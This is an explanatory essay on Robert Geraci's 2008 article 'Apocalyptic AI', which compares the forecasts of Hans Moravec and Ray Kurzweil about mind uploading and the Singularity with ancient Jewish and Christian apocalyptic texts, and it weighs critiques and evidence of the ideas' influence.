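# Robert Geraci's 2008 article "Apocalyptic AI: Religion and the Promise of Artificial Intelligence"

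## The article and the books it is about

Robert M. Geraci's *Apocalyptic AI* (2008) is a religion scholar's article about popular science books on robots and artificial intelligence. Geraci argues that these books, especially those by the roboticist Hans Moravec and the inventor Ray Kurzweil, repeat the pattern of early Jewish and Christian belief about the end of the world. Early believers felt out of place in a corrupt world and hoped for a heavenly one, where they would live in purified bodies. On Geraci's reading, the modern authors are frustrated by the limits of the human body and look forward to a virtual world, which they expect to enter by copying their minds into machines, and they present this hope as a finding of science.

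*Apocalyptic AI* appears on pages 138 to 166 of volume 76, issue 1, of the *Journal of the American Academy of Religion*. "Apocalyptic AI" is Geraci's own name for the kind of writing he discusses. His thesis, stated on page 138 and quoted by Bishop (2021) in *The Coming Kingdom*, is that its writers have taken over "the categories of Jewish and Christian apocalyptic theologies" and put them to supposedly secular use. On the next two pages, in a passage quoted by Thelot (2026) in *The AI Apocalypse*, he credits Moravec and Kurzweil with imagining a "fantastic paradise" of robotics and AI. On page 154, he describes the future inhabitants of that paradise, who will live forever "as cyborgs, robots, or software".

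Geraci was teaching religious studies at Manhattan College in New York when he developed the idea. According to AI and Faith's *Dr. Robert M Geraci*, he now holds a chair in religion and culture at Knox College and has been a visiting researcher at Carnegie Mellon University's Robotics Institute, where Moravec worked.

The 2008 article is the second of three related works by Geraci. The first, "Spiritual Robots" (2006), noted the odd place of the body in this literature, where the immortal self needs a computer to live in but the human body no longer matters. Ali (2019), in *"White Crisis" and/as "Existential Risk"*, quotes the essay's term for this, "misembodiment". The essay also connected Buddhist and Shinto ideas with Japan's readier welcome for robots. The 2008 article then compared the Western books with the ancient texts. Geraci's 2010 book from Oxford University Press, also titled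 *Apocalyptic AI*, added interviews with roboticists, AI researchers and devotees of Second Life, an online world in which users move about and meet through virtual bodies. It also examined how the ideas had affected research funding, the study of the mind and the question of whether a robot could be a person.

### The vocabulary and the ancient texts

Strictly, an apocalypse is a text that reports a divine revelation. Geraci and Robinson (2019) point out in *Introduction to the Symposium on Artificial Intelligence and Apocalypticism* that the word commonly means the end of the world, whether caused by God, nuclear war or ecological collapse.

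Apocalypticism is the belief that a perfect world will soon replace the present corrupt one, though scholars define it differently. John J. Collins, a historian of ancient Judaism whose definition Bishop quotes, defines it as the belief that God has revealed the imminent end of the struggle between good and evil. Ali describes a looser modern usage, which covers any belief that the world will end very soon, probably in a catastrophe. The difference affects Geraci's comparison because Moravec and Kurzweil do not wait for God, and so do not meet Collins's definition taken literally. They also fit the looser one badly, since they mainly predict a better world.

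Millenarianism is closer to their mood. Ali defines it as the expectation that the end of the world and a new earthly paradise are near. The name comes from the thousand-year reign of Christ in the Book of Revelation. Some scholars use "millenarianism" only for a violent arrival of the new age and "millennialism" for a peaceful one. Thelot adopts this distinction, but Ali does not.

For the ancient side Geraci draws on a small group of Jewish and Christian writings:

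- 1 Enoch is a collection of Jewish works, the oldest from around the third century BCE, in which the patriarch Enoch tours the heavens and learns of the judgment awaiting fallen angels and the wicked.
- 4 Ezra, a Jewish text from about 100 CE, a generation after Rome destroyed the Temple in Jerusalem, presents Ezra demanding to know why God lets Israel suffer and receiving visions of an age to come.
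- 2 Baruch, from the same period and prompted by the same disaster, promises that the righteous dead will rise and take on the splendour of angels.
- Paul's letters, the earliest surviving Christian documents, tell their readers to expect Christ's return and a changed body, because "flesh and blood" cannot inherit God's kingdom.
- Revelation, the last book of the New Testament, narrates God's war against evil, Christ's thousand-year reign and the descent of a New Jerusalem.

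In *The Popular Appeal of Apocalyptic AI*, Geraci (2010) summarizes his earlier article and says these writings share the conviction that God will soon defeat the forces that make good people suffer, and that this outcome is already part of God's plan. He deliberately puts Jewish and Christian texts together. In a passage of the 2010 book that Ali quotes, he argues that the two traditions are similar enough to compare and that modern writers have inherited both.

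### The forecast, step by step

The modern texts are Moravec's books *Mind Children* (1988) and *Robot* (1999), and Kurzweil's *The Age of Spiritual Machines* (1999) and *The Singularity Is Near* (2005). Both men also wrote shorter pieces that show the calculations behind their predictions.

The books start from the falling price of computing. *When will computer hardware match the human brain?* (Moravec, 1998) plotted how much computing a thousand dollars bought from 1900 onwards. That amount doubled every two years after the Second World War, every 18 months in the 1980s and, by Moravec's estimate, every 12 months in the late 1990s. Engineers had often predicted that the trend would stop. Moravec answered that they had also predicted this in the mid-1970s, and that the industry had then found the money and methods to go faster.

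Kurzweil (2001) turned the trend into a general law in *The Law of Accelerating Returns*. He argued that each stage of evolution creates more capable methods, which are then used to build the next stage sooner. Successful methods also attract more resources, so the rate of growth itself increases. Any single technology eventually reaches its limits, and another replaces it. Kurzweil counted chips as the fifth such technology in computing, after electromechanical calculators, relays, vacuum tubes and separate transistors. He expected Moore's Law, the regular doubling of the number of transistors on a chip, to end by 2019 and the growth to continue without it.

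Kurzweil wrote that if the rate of progress doubles every decade, the twenty-first century will bring about 20,000 years of progress at the 2001 rate. (Doubling alone gives closer to 15,000, but he also held that the acceleration was speeding up.) He thought most forecasters went wrong by assuming that progress would continue at its current pace. A short stretch of an exponential curve looks straight, and people judge by the stretch they have lived through.

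To work out how much computing a mind requires, Moravec began with the retina, which he considered the best understood piece of nervous tissue. By his estimate, it detects edges and movements at a million points, ten times a second. A robot vision program needs about 100 instructions for each detection, so matching the retina takes a billion instructions a second, or 1,000 MIPS (millions of instructions per second). The brain is roughly 100,000 times as large as the retina, which gives 100 million MIPS. If computers kept improving at the pace of the late 1990s, cheap machines of that power would arrive in the 2020s.

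This method is rough, and Moravec's own estimates changed. Moravec (1994), in *Robots Inherit Human Minds*, had put the brain's capacity at just ten thousand times the retina's. But if computing capacity doubles every year, a tenfold error shifts the predicted date by only a little over three years.

The link from hardware to intelligence is weaker. Hanson and Moravec (1998) disagreed about it in a published exchange on the 1998 paper. Robin Hanson, an economist, observed that many AI researchers blamed their slow progress on the amount of knowledge they had to encode. If they were right, there was no particular reason for AI to keep pace with processor speed.

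Kurzweil proposed to get the software by reverse-engineering the brain, the subject of a whole chapter of *The Singularity Is Near* (2005). Moravec thought that imitating nervous systems directly was too slow, and preferred to develop robots through the same stages as animal evolution. In the 1994 text he laid out four generations of robots, each lasting about a decade.

| Decade | Computing power (MIPS) | Comparable to | New ability |
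|---|---|---|---|
| 2000–2010 | 1,000 | Reptile | General-purpose perception, handling and movement |
| 2010–2020 | 30,000 | Mammal | Learning from reward and punishment |
| 2020–2030 | 1,000,000 | Primate | Simulating an action before trying it |
| 2030–2040 | 30,000,000 | Human | Reasoning |

The books' dates for human-level machines follow the same timetable. In *Interview with robotics scientist Hans Moravec*, Blair summarises *Mind Children* as expecting machines to match people intellectually by 2040. The publisher's description of Moravec's *Robot* (1999) also gives 2040 for machines that equal humans, and 2050 for machines that surpass them. Kurzweil's date is earlier. *Machines of Loving Grace* (2025) reports that he has repeatedly named 2029, now three years off, as the year by which an AI will do everything a human can.

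The next step is from machines that equal humans to machines that far surpass them. Kurzweil's 2001 essay imagines a thousand scientists, each a thousand times more intelligent than a human scientist and thinking a thousand times faster. They do a millennium of work in a year, including work on making themselves more intelligent. He calls the result the Singularity, change so fast that it amounts to "a rupture in the fabric of human history". The word comes from mathematics, where a function reaches a singularity when its value goes to infinity. Kurzweil concedes that the growth is not infinite and only looks vertical to an unaided human. He dates the Singularity to 2045, when, he says, people will have multiplied their intelligence a billionfold by merging with their machines.

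Moravec pictured people spending the same decades in a long retirement. Robot companies would do all the work, and governments would tax them to pay everyone a pension, gradually lowering the retirement age towards birth. Around 2050 people would live much as well-placed hunter-gatherers once had, in what he called "paradise with plumbing". Voters would keep the companies obedient through laws built into the machines' motives.

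Moravec and Kurzweil expected that people would eventually stop living as pensioners and leave their biological bodies by uploading, which means copying a person's mind from the brain into a machine. In the operation described in *Mind Children*, a robot surgeon scans the top layer of a conscious patient's brain, writes a program that behaves the same way, lets the program take over from that layer, and removes the tissue once the patient notices no difference. The surgeon repeats this layer by layer until the skull is empty and the mind is running on a computer. In *The Age of Spiritual Machines*, Kurzweil expected people to move their minds into machines well before the end of the twenty-first century.

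Moravec and Kurzweil both rely on pattern identity, the view that a person is a pattern of information, so an exact enough copy is the same person. On this view, backup copies would make a person immortal. Geraci notes that Moravec and Kurzweil also suggest that powerful enough computers could bring back the dead by simulating them in sufficient detail. Someone who rejects pattern identity will think the surgeon's patient has died and been replaced.

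In the last step, which has no date, machine intelligence leaves the Earth and turns the matter it meets into more of itself. In *Robot*, Moravec calls this a "Mind Fire" sweeping the universe. Kurzweil divides all of history into six epochs. The first five run from physics and chemistry through life, brains and technology to the merger of humans with their machines, and he names the sixth "The Universe Wakes Up".

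Moravec and Kurzweil differ more on the role of humans than their shared outline suggests. Moravec regards robots as heirs, "children of our minds", and thinks people should be glad to be outdone by them, though many may choose to join them. Kurzweil insists in the 2001 essay that the civilisation after the Singularity will still be human. Other authors in Geraci's group depart further from the outline. Kevin Warwick, a British engineer, for example, expects people to add computers to their brains and keep their bodies.

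### Why popular books

Geraci chose to study bestsellers rather than laboratory research. He explains in *The Popular Appeal of Apocalyptic AI* that such books shape how individuals, companies and governments talk about a new technology, and so supply reasons to fund it. Because they can do this whether or not their predictions come true, he can study the promises without first deciding if they are sound. The 2010 book makes the point more strongly. *Geraci Introduction and Ch. 1*, a set of course notes from Augsburg University, quotes him as calling popular science "critical to technoscientific power".

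Popular and technical writing are not always easy to tell apart. Hanson had also asked for the sort of argument that a more scholarly version of Moravec's paper would contain. Moravec agreed that it was "a popular chapter", but said this was pretty much his style "even in technical papers".

Still, the article's choice of material means it can show what a few prominent authors promised the public, but not that religious hopes guide the daily work of building robots. Geraci agrees, writing that Western robotics research mostly does not depend on these promises and that they have no bearing on its details. When he visited the Robotics Institute, many people there told him they had never discussed Moravec's or Kurzweil's claims before, although many of the older faculty knew Moravec personally and many had read *Mind Children*.

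## The parallel: dualism, alienation, a new world and new bodies

In the abstract of the 2008 article, Geraci names three elements of early Jewish and Christian apocalypticism: alienation within the world, desire for a heavenly new world, and the transformation of people so that they can live there in purified bodies. Geraci and Robinson list four, starting with dualism, by which Geraci means a division of reality into a good side and a bad side. The extra item changes little, because it only lists separately what Geraci treats in his 2010 summary as the cause of alienation. He reasons that people who think the valuable part of themselves is stuck inside a worthless part will feel trapped.

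### Dualism

In 4 Ezra 7:50, an angel tells Ezra that God made two worlds. The present world is full of sorrow and sickness, and the righteous must pass through it to reach the next. The division is mainly between two ages. 4 Ezra does mention souls that leave the body at death, but they await the resurrection.

In the modern books, according to Geraci and Robinson, the division is between mind and body, and also between machine and biology and between software and hardware. Both dualisms have a good side that will replace a bad one, but they divide different things.

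The word "dualism" can also mislead, because philosophers mostly use it for the view, associated with Descartes, that the mind is not physical. Moravec does not believe that. In *Dualism Through Reductionism* (1986), he assumes that mind comes entirely from interacting matter and asks what makes someone the same person over time. One answer, which he calls body identity, is the stuff of a particular body. His own answer, pattern identity, is "the pattern and the process going on in my head and body".

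Moravec tests the two views on an imaginary matter transmitter. The machine scans a traveller, takes the body apart atom by atom, and sends the description to a receiver, which builds a duplicate from local atoms. Body identity implies that the machine has killed the traveller, while pattern identity implies that the traveller has arrived. If two receivers pick up the signal, Moravec holds that both arrivals are the traveller, just as two printed copies of a sentence are one message. In his view they become different people only as their experiences diverge, so destroying one immediately kills nobody, but destroying one after a year is murder.

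Moravec grants that this view has "clear dualistic implications", since a mind that can move between machines has an identity apart from any of them. He went further in *Simulation, Consciousness, Existence* (1998), where he adopted Plato's view that mathematical objects are real and argued that brains, robots and even books are only ways of looking at minds that exist as abstract relationships. This makes matter secondary, so it is hard to call the position materialism in the usual sense.

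The 1986 version is materialist and does not by itself rank mind above body. Someone could accept pattern identity and be happy with flesh. Moravec bases the ranking on separate judgements about engineering. In *After Life*, Moravec (1989) complains that protein is stable only in a narrow range of temperature and pressure, and that neurons switch less than a thousand times a second while computer components already manage billions. He also firmly believes that the process is worth saving and the rest is "mere jelly". Geraci's charge of dualism is therefore right about what Moravec values, but it does not imply that Moravec started from a belief in immaterial souls.

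Andrew Sloane, an Australian theologian, objects to the ranking itself in *Disposable Bodies, Disabled Minds, and Christian Hope* (2023). He argues that uploading is really a way to preserve rational agency, and that people with severe intellectual disabilities have no place in such a future. His brother Alisdair suffered a brain injury at eight and could never again follow a complex argument. A faithful copy of Alisdair's mind would keep the injury, and repairing the copy would require someone to decide what a normal mind is. Sloane admits that Christians face a related problem, because some disability theologians object that healing people at the resurrection would erase part of who they are.

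### Alienation

4 Ezra opens with Ezra lying awake in Babylon, thirty years after the fall of Jerusalem. He asks God whether the Babylonians behave any better than the people they conquered. His complaint, both political and moral, is that the wicked rule and the righteous suffer. Paul locates the trouble inside the person as well, writing in 1 Corinthians 15:56 that "the sting of death is sin".

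Moravec and Kurzweil object instead that people learn slowly, forget quickly and die after a few decades. Nobody is to blame for these limits, so there is no oppressor to overthrow. Geraci quotes *Mind Children*, where Moravec calls the "wanton loss of knowledge and function" the worst thing about a person's death.

Still, the difference is smaller than a contrast between politics and biology suggests. In 4 Ezra 4, the angel tells Ezra that a mortal mind cannot grasp the ways of God. In chapter 7, Ezra wishes the mind had never been made from dust, because people know they will perish, and he thinks the animals are better off. This is close to Moravec's complaint about a mind tied to a body that dies, although Ezra mostly fears the judgement after death.

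The emotional parallel is weaker. Geraci says the limits of the body cause "despair" among these authors, but Moravec's own words are milder. In 1986 he wrote of the "annoying certainty" that machines would overtake people in every area. In *After Life*, he found it "disappointing" to think of living for ages while machines explained their discoveries to us in baby talk.

That complaint also depends on Moravec's forecast. Ezra is already miserable when his visions begin, and they answer his misery. Moravec is partly unhappy about machines that did not yet exist, so his prediction creates some of the discontent that uploading is supposed to cure. His complaints about forgetting and dying don't depend on the forecast, since people minded both long before anyone thought of robots.

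### The new world

In Revelation 21, John sees a new heaven and a new earth, and a city coming down from God in which there is no more death, mourning or pain. Moravec's *The Senses Have no Future* (1997) describes the machines' expansion into space as a "bubble of Mind" growing at nearly the speed of light. Geraci also quotes Kurzweil, who expects "dumb" matter to become "exquisitely sublime forms of intelligence". These visions are close in scale to John's, since in each case a new order permanently replaces the physical world.

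Moravec's new world is much less clearly heavenly. Geraci writes that its inhabitants will "cast aside pain and want" (2008, p. 154, quoted by Bishop), a description that fits Kurzweil's future far better. Moravec's *Pigs in Cyberspace* (1992) describes a market economy in which minds must earn their memory and processing time. Those that cannot cover their costs shrink and disappear, or merge with others. Uploaded humans do badly there because they have to run a clumsy simulated body, while their AI competitors do not. Moravec's 1994 talk is harsher still, with slow minds likely to be eaten by their neighbours.

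Geraci and Robinson also compare the order of events, a comparison they take from Geraci's 2010 book. In Revelation, Christ's thousand-year reign on Earth comes before the New Jerusalem. The technological version also begins with a paradise on Earth, and biological life ends later.

Moravec lays this out in biblical language in the 1994 talk. The "garden of earthly delights" is for the meek, and those who want to eat from the tree of knowledge must leave. Anyone who wishes to become a machine without limits gives up legal standing as a human, accepts a severance payment and moves into space, though voters might let people hedge by leaving a copy behind. In the 1997 essay, the expanding bubble eventually swallows the Earth too. The planet's defenders cannot stop this, and its people may carry on as simulations without noticing any change.

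4 Ezra matches the two stages even more closely than Revelation does. In chapter 7, the Messiah reigns for four hundred years, and then he and every other human die. The world is silent for seven days before the dead rise. Kurzweil has no clear equivalent, because he expects people to merge with their machines rather than retire in comfort first.

The plainest difference between the stories is that God brings about the new world in the ancient one, while evolution, continued through technology, does so in the modern one. But Geraci argues that both make the outcome certain. In 4 Ezra 4, God has measured out the times and will not act until the measure is full. Kurzweil's law of accelerating returns likewise puts history on a schedule that individuals can do little to change. Geraci notes that Hugo de Garis, another AI researcher he discusses, even suggests that the rise of superior machines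 may be built into the laws of physics.

The God of the apocalypses defeats evil for the sake of the righteous, who will be there to enjoy the result, but evolution guarantees nothing to anyone. In his 1986 essay, Moravec offers people much less than the righteous receive. Even someone with endless backups must keep changing to survive, in directions they did not choose, and in the very long run the original individual is "always doomed". Minds will swap memories until the idea of a separate self grows fuzzy. He concludes that it makes no ultimate difference whether machines carry on our heritage alone or together with uploaded people. Yet elsewhere in the same essay he also seems to promise personal immortality.

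### New bodies

The fullest ancient discussion of the new body is in 1 Corinthians 15. Paul imagines someone asking how the dead rise and what kind of body they will have, and he answers by comparing the body to a seed, which is sown as a bare grain and comes up as a plant. In the same way, the dead body is corruptible, dishonoured and weak, and the risen one is incorruptible, glorious and powerful. The translation published by the US Conference of Catholic Bishops reads, "It is sown a natural body; it is raised a spiritual body." Those still alive at the end will also change, in an instant, when the last trumpet sounds.

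Moravec gives a similar account of the end of his uploading operation in *After Life*. Once the skull is empty, the abandoned body goes into spasms and dies. The patient experiences a moment of quiet and darkness, then opens new eyes in a body "of the style, color, and material of your choice". The patient can now think a thousand times faster and has backups in case of accident.

In both passages, the old body dies or changes, the new one is stronger and does not decay, and the person survives. They also share the more specific idea that the present body, flesh and blood for Paul and protein and neurons for Moravec, is unfit for the world to come.

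The details differ in ways that affect the comparison:

- **Who decides.** In Paul's account, as Posen Library's *The Spiritual Body* translates it, God gives each seed a body "as he has chosen". Moravec's patient picks one like a customer.
- **What happens to the old body.** Paul's seed grows into the plant, so the buried body has some part in the risen one. Moravec's surgeon throws the old body away.
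- **How many there can be.** Paul expects one risen body for each person. Pattern identity allows any number of copies.
- **Where the change ends.** Paul's risen people have bodies forever. Moravec thinks that uploaded minds may eventually lose theirs.

English translations can hide the last difference. The Posen text has "physical body" where the USCCB has "natural body", and the word "physical" makes the contrasting spiritual body sound like no body at all. Paul's Greek word, *psychikos*, comes from *psyche*, meaning soul or life. He uses it earlier in the letter for people who lack God's spirit, and those people have physical bodies like everyone else. He is contrasting a body that has ordinary life with one that God's spirit animates.

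Other ancient passages are even clearer that resurrection involves the body. *Mormon Bodies and Mind Uploading* (2015), an essay by a religious supporter of transhumanism, cites Paul alongside Job, who expects to see God in the flesh, and Luke, whose risen Jesus has "flesh and bones". In 2 Baruch 49 to 51, Baruch asks almost the same question as Paul's imagined critic. God replies that the earth will first return the dead exactly as they were, so that the living can recognise them, and that the angelic splendour will come only afterwards. Sloane concludes that Christians hope for a new physical creation with embodied people, and he cannot see how a virtual life could be a Christian's final state.

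Geraci says the modern authors expect uploaded minds to live in robots first and give them up later, since in Kurzweil's words "a virtual body will do just fine" in a virtual place. The likeness to Paul is strongest while uploaded people still have robot or virtual bodies.

Two writers in Geraci's group do not fit this pattern well. Kevin Warwick's cyborgs are in one way closer than uploaded minds to Paul's statement that the perishable body will "put on" imperishability, because they keep the bodies they have and add to them. But Warwick's future is hardly a paradise. As Bishop describes Warwick's 2050 scenario, machines seek to dominate and may use humans as slaves. David Levy, a British chess master who writes about robots, never quite explains whether people will upload or become cyborgs, though Geraci reports that he later expressed sympathy for Moravec and Kurzweil.

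Geraci's phrase "cyborgs, robots, or software" is broad enough to cover everyone in the group. That makes his claim about them easier to defend but less informative, since almost any greatly improved body would count as purified.

### The return of the dead

Uploading would help only people who live to see it, but Moravec also wanted to bring back the dead. Ed Regis, in a book that The New Atlantis quotes, reports that by the time of *Mind Children* Moravec had worked out how a powerful enough computer might reconstruct someone like Isaac Newton from whatever information about him survived.

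In the 1997 essay, minds "somewhere intermediate between Sherlock Holmes and God" do this for everybody. They study evidence on the scale of the solar system, work out the past in microscopic detail, and simulate it along with the people who lived in it. Moravec estimates that a brain takes less than 10¹⁵ bits to store, and allows a thousand times more for the body and its surroundings. The human population of the time would then fit in about 10²⁸ bits. By his reading of a theoretical limit in physics, the matter in one human body could hold 10⁴⁵ bits, enough to store that population 10¹⁷ times over.

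The difficulty is therefore whether enough evidence about the dead survives, not storage, since no amount of computing power will recover information that is gone. On pattern identity, a copy of Newton is Newton only if it is accurate enough. Moravec expects many of the replays to be artistic variations or outright fiction, so by his own standard the people in those replays would not be the people who died.

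The purpose of resurrection also differs. In 2 Baruch and Revelation, the dead rise to face judgement, after which the righteous stop suffering. Moravec's dead return because a vast mind happens to be thinking about the past. They relive their history, presumably including its wars and diseases, and may do so many times. He adds that our own lives are probably such replays. Geraci is right to call this resurrection, as Moravec does, but it is no longer connected with justice.

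A cruder form of the idea now exists in chatbots and avatars built from a dead person's messages and social media. *AI and the Afterlife*, a report from the British religion think tank Theos, describes these and treats mind uploading as a far more extreme proposal. In 1986 Moravec suggested something in between. A person would wear a small computer for most of their life while it learned to imitate them, first well enough to fool friends on the phone. When they died, it would take over in a mechanical body. He offered this as a way to survive, but it fits badly with his definition of a person, because a machine could learn to reproduce someone's behaviour without the same process going on inside it.

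### Whether a mind can leave its body

In *Mind Uploading and Embodied Cognition* (2019), Victoria Lorrimar, a theologian in Australia, questions uploading on the basis of embodied cognition, the view that thinking depends on the body as well as the brain. She begins with everyday metaphors. People speak of a warm welcome because affection often comes with physical warmth, and they say the stock market plummets because they have seen levels rise and fall. She also cites brain scans that show thinking involving many areas at once, and experiments in which robots that could move and sense their surroundings processed information better. If thinking depends this much on the body, a copy of the brain alone would leave out part of the mind.

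How much it would leave out depends on the version of the theory. Lorrimar takes three from the philosopher Lawrence Shapiro:

- **Conceptualization:** the concepts a creature has depend on its senses and movements.
- **Replacement:** direct contact between body and environment does much of what older theories explained by representations in the mind.
- **Constitution:** the mind is partly made of things outside the brain, possibly including external objects.

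The best reply is to give the uploaded mind a body, as Lorrimar reports that supporters of uploading already propose. She quotes Kurzweil, who says that "a reinstantiated mind will need a body" and imagines an improved virtual one. Moravec also says that an uploaded human would need a consistent sense of having a body to stay sane, since people begin to hallucinate after twelve hours in a sensory deprivation tank.

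This reply works fairly well against the first two versions. If the body matters because of the signals it sends and how it responds, a sufficiently good simulation could supply both. The constitution version requires the copy to include the body and some of its surroundings, which is roughly what Moravec's extra factor of a thousand was for. A critic could still say that living tissue contributes something no simulation can reproduce, but that would apply equally to a simulated brain, so it is an objection to computer minds in general.

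Embodied cognition is a greater problem for the last stage of Moravec's future, when competition pushes uploaded people to save resources by giving up their simulated bodies. They would first simplify their senses, then replace their inner mental processes with programs bought from AIs. Moravec largely agrees with his critics here, writing that the mind left at the end "would be hardly human" because it would have become an AI.

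Lorrimar points out that Paul's imperishable body, like uploading, is a radical departure from life as people know it. She does not conclude that Christians must reject uploading. She would rather theologians studied how new kinds of body might change worship and belief than protested that such bodies are incompatible with religious apocalypticism.

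## Where the likeness comes from and what influence it has had

Geraci's comparison is the first step in a longer argument:

1. The modern books resemble the ancient apocalypses.
2. Their authors inherited the pattern from Western religious culture and did not arrive at it by chance.
3. The religious pattern gives their forecasts authority.
4. That authority affects what the public thinks about AI and which research gets money.

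The 2008 article covers both Apocalyptic AI's resemblance to religious apocalypticism and its inheritance from it. The abstract also describes Apocalyptic AI as giving scientific authority to apocalyptic ideas. Geraci's 2010 article adds the reverse, that Apocalyptic AI authors use themes of salvation to give their books "cultural authority", citing a 2007 work and his 2010 book rather than the 2008 article. Both claims could be true. Moravec's graphs might lead a reader to take immortality seriously, and a reader who already longs for it might trust the graphs too much. But the 2010 article has little evidence that religious themes make the books more persuasive, since Geraci does not compare these books with forecasts that promised less.

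The 2008 abstract has nothing about public opinion or funding. Geraci made that case in 2010, in the article and the book.

### Inheritance or a common wish

In 2010 Geraci put the inheritance claim strongly, writing that belief in uploading and superhuman machines is "the result of pervasive Judaeo-Christian apocalyptic beliefs". He admits that nobody could have predicted the wish to upload by studying ancient Christianity, but he thinks the connection is clear in hindsight. Such connections are easy to find afterwards, because Christianity is old and varied enough to contain a precedent for most hopes.

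The obvious rival explanation is that people do not want to die, and anyone who thinks hard about escaping death will arrive at similar ideas. William Sims Bainbridge, a sociologist and transhumanist whom Geraci discusses, holds a version of this view. He thinks religion offers psychological compensation for rewards that people cannot get, and that technology will eventually supply those rewards. On that account, Paul and Moravec respond to the same wish, and Moravec need not have borrowed from religion.

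Fear of death explains the hope for immortality and for the return of the dead. It may also explain the early dates, since forecasters who want to be rescued need the rescue to come before they die. It does not explain the predictions that the whole universe will turn into mind, or that a paradise on Earth will come before the end of biological life. Geraci and Robinson see the "obvious influence" of Christ's thousand-year reign in that sequence.

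But Moravec's forecast leads to the same sequence without borrowing from Revelation. Robots that do people's jobs are easier to build than machines that hold a person's mind, so the long retirement comes first. And if machine intelligence keeps growing, it will eventually need more matter than the Earth has.

The religious vocabulary is better evidence of religious influence. Moravec refers to the garden and the tree of knowledge, and Kurzweil describes his work as a "spiritual quest" and talks about the need for a new religion. Both men clearly knew the tradition they were echoing. Still, a writer can reach a conclusion from a graph and then use language from Genesis to describe it.

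The case for inheritance would be stronger if Geraci traced how the pattern reached these particular authors. He cites the historian David Noble, who argued that Western technology often grew out of Christian projects, such as the attempt to recover Adam's lost perfection. Noble's argument makes inheritance plausible for Western engineering in general. It is easier to accept the weaker claim that most people dislike dying, and that people who grow up with stories of a coming kingdom are more likely to imagine their escape from death as such a kingdom.

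The theologian Ted Peters doubts that Moravec and Kurzweil are apocalyptic, because they have high social status. Geraci (2020), in *A Hydra-Logical Approach*, replies that some ancient apocalyptic communities were not on the margins of society either. His reply allows the two to be called apocalyptic, but it also weakens hardship as a possible explanation of why apocalyptic hopes arise.

Ali reports that Geraci's 2008 article also connects these authors' outlook with Cold War anxieties about nuclear proliferation. This would help explain the timing, much as the loss of the Temple helps explain 4 Ezra. But the frustrations Moravec describes are mostly about slow neurons and fragile protein rather than nuclear weapons. Nuclear fear also cannot be enough by itself, since popular robotics looks very different in Japan, the only country to have suffered nuclear attack.

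### The comparison with Japan

Geraci uses Japan to show that a society's religious background affects what it expects of robots. In Shinto, Japan's indigenous tradition, a spiritual power called *kami* can be present in trees, rocks and rivers, and in things people make. Minoru Asada, a roboticist at Osaka University, has said that Japanese people think even a glass or a wall has a soul, and so regard a machine as "a friend or partner". When factories first installed industrial robots, Shinto priests often performed rituals and workers brought flowers. In 1928 Makoto Nishimura built a golden automaton to celebrate Emperor Hirohito's accession, and it looked so much like a Buddhist sculpture that some people prayed to it.

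The best-known example is a remark by the roboticist Masahiro Mori that robots have "the potential for buddhahood". Geraci warns against making too much of it. Mori believes everything has the buddha-nature, and he has denied that anyone can be sure a robot will ever be conscious. In the 2020 article, Geraci draws on the scholar Takeshi Kimura and adds that Mori wrote several books on Buddhism as an engineer and lay believer. Mori also thought that a robot design contest could give its participants Zen experiences without their realising it.

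The robots in these examples belong to the present world, and people don't have to give up their bodies to join them. Geraci calls Japanese expectations of robots more mundane and pragmatic than Kurzweil's. This counts against the idea that fear of death is enough to produce Apocalyptic AI, since Japanese people presumably fear death too.

But one comparison cannot show that religion causes the difference, because Japan and the United States also differ in industry, public policy and popular fiction. Geraci cites Selma Šabanović's research that Japan's label as a "robot nation" came from deliberate policy and communication strategies, though he thinks religion contributed. He also uses different kinds of sources for the two countries. For America he reads forecasts by inventors and engineers, but for Japan he relies partly on English-language books by outside observers, who may have been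 especially interested in what looked foreign.

In 2010 Geraci asked for considerably more data and named India as a country whose religious influence on robotics was unknown. He later published a book on religion and science in South India, which gives him a third case. *Religiosity and Attitudes towards Robots* (2024) instead used a global survey of 1,263 people to look for effects of religiosity on attitudes to robots. But such a survey has difficulty testing Geraci's claim. He follows Ian Reader, a scholar of Japanese religion, in holding that people absorb religious ideas from their culture without recognising them as religious. Someone could therefore score low on religiosity and still think about robots in a Shinto way.

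### The evidence of influence

To show influence, Geraci would need cases where someone believed or did something different because of Apocalyptic AI. Much of his 2010 evidence shows only that people had come across it.

Geraci surveyed robotics enthusiasts and found that 30 percent had read at least one Apocalyptic AI book, most often one by Moravec or Kurzweil. He publicised the survey through the website robots.net "and elsewhere", and does not give the number of respondents. People who follow a robotics website and choose to answer a survey probably read more about robots than most people do, and those who had read Moravec did not necessarily believe him.

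Claims about public opinion need a sample of the public, and the reading habits of robot hobbyists are clearly a poor guide to what everyone else thinks. For *Scary Robots*, Cave and Coughlan surveyed a nationally representative sample of people in the UK on eight common narratives about AI, four optimistic and four pessimistic. Only 42 percent of respondents could give a plausible definition of AI.

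When Geraci visited Carnegie Mellon, many people there had never discussed the claims, which is evidence against their influence. Most of the graduate students had arrived after Moravec left, and those who knew the ideas had often come across them in science fiction. Novelists tend to treat uploading as a source of trouble. In Charles Stross's *Accelerando* (2005), some machines use uploaded human minds as currency. Geraci argues that such stories still make the promises familiar and comfortable, but they could just as easily put readers off.

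Engineers took the subject seriously enough to argue about it. In June 2008 *IEEE Spectrum*, a magazine with more than 385,000 professional readers, ran a special report on the Singularity. Most contributors agreed that a computer could in principle equal a human brain, but almost all thought this was at least centuries away. That estimate now looks far too cautious. Geraci takes the report as proof that the movement was not just for "the technologically illiterate". That is fair, although a magazine can also cover an idea because it is popular but most experts think it is wrong.

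His evidence from government is stronger, but much of it concerns nanotechnology. Congress invited Kurzweil to speak in support of the National Nanotechnology Initiative while it was considering the initiative. The law that President Bush signed in December 2003 included concerns about human cyborgs and hyperintelligent machines. In 2007, a report from Congress's Joint Economic Committee cited Kurzweil, discussed the Singularity, and concluded that "it is difficult to overestimate nanotechnology's likely implications for society".

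Geraci says that advocacy by "Kurzweil and others" led Congress to double its spending on nanotechnology research. This is his boldest causal claim, but he does not separate Kurzweil's part from everyone else's. Politicians could also have accepted Kurzweil's growth curves and promises of economic change without caring about immortality, in which case the religious form of his forecast did not influence them.

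The publisher's description of Geraci's 2010 book claims that Apocalyptic AI helped make robotics and AI research a priority at the National Science Foundation (NSF), which funds much American science. Geraci can point to Mihail Roco, the NSF's senior adviser on nanotechnology, and Bainbridge, a programme director there, who edited the proceedings of a government-sponsored 2001 conference and argued that enhancing human performance should be a national priority. Bainbridge was also a founding member of the Order of Cosmic Engineers, a group that wants to make uploading possible. The presence of a believer inside a funding agency is better evidence of influence than a citation in a report, but to prove an effect on funding, Geraci would have to identify money that the agency would otherwise have spent differently.

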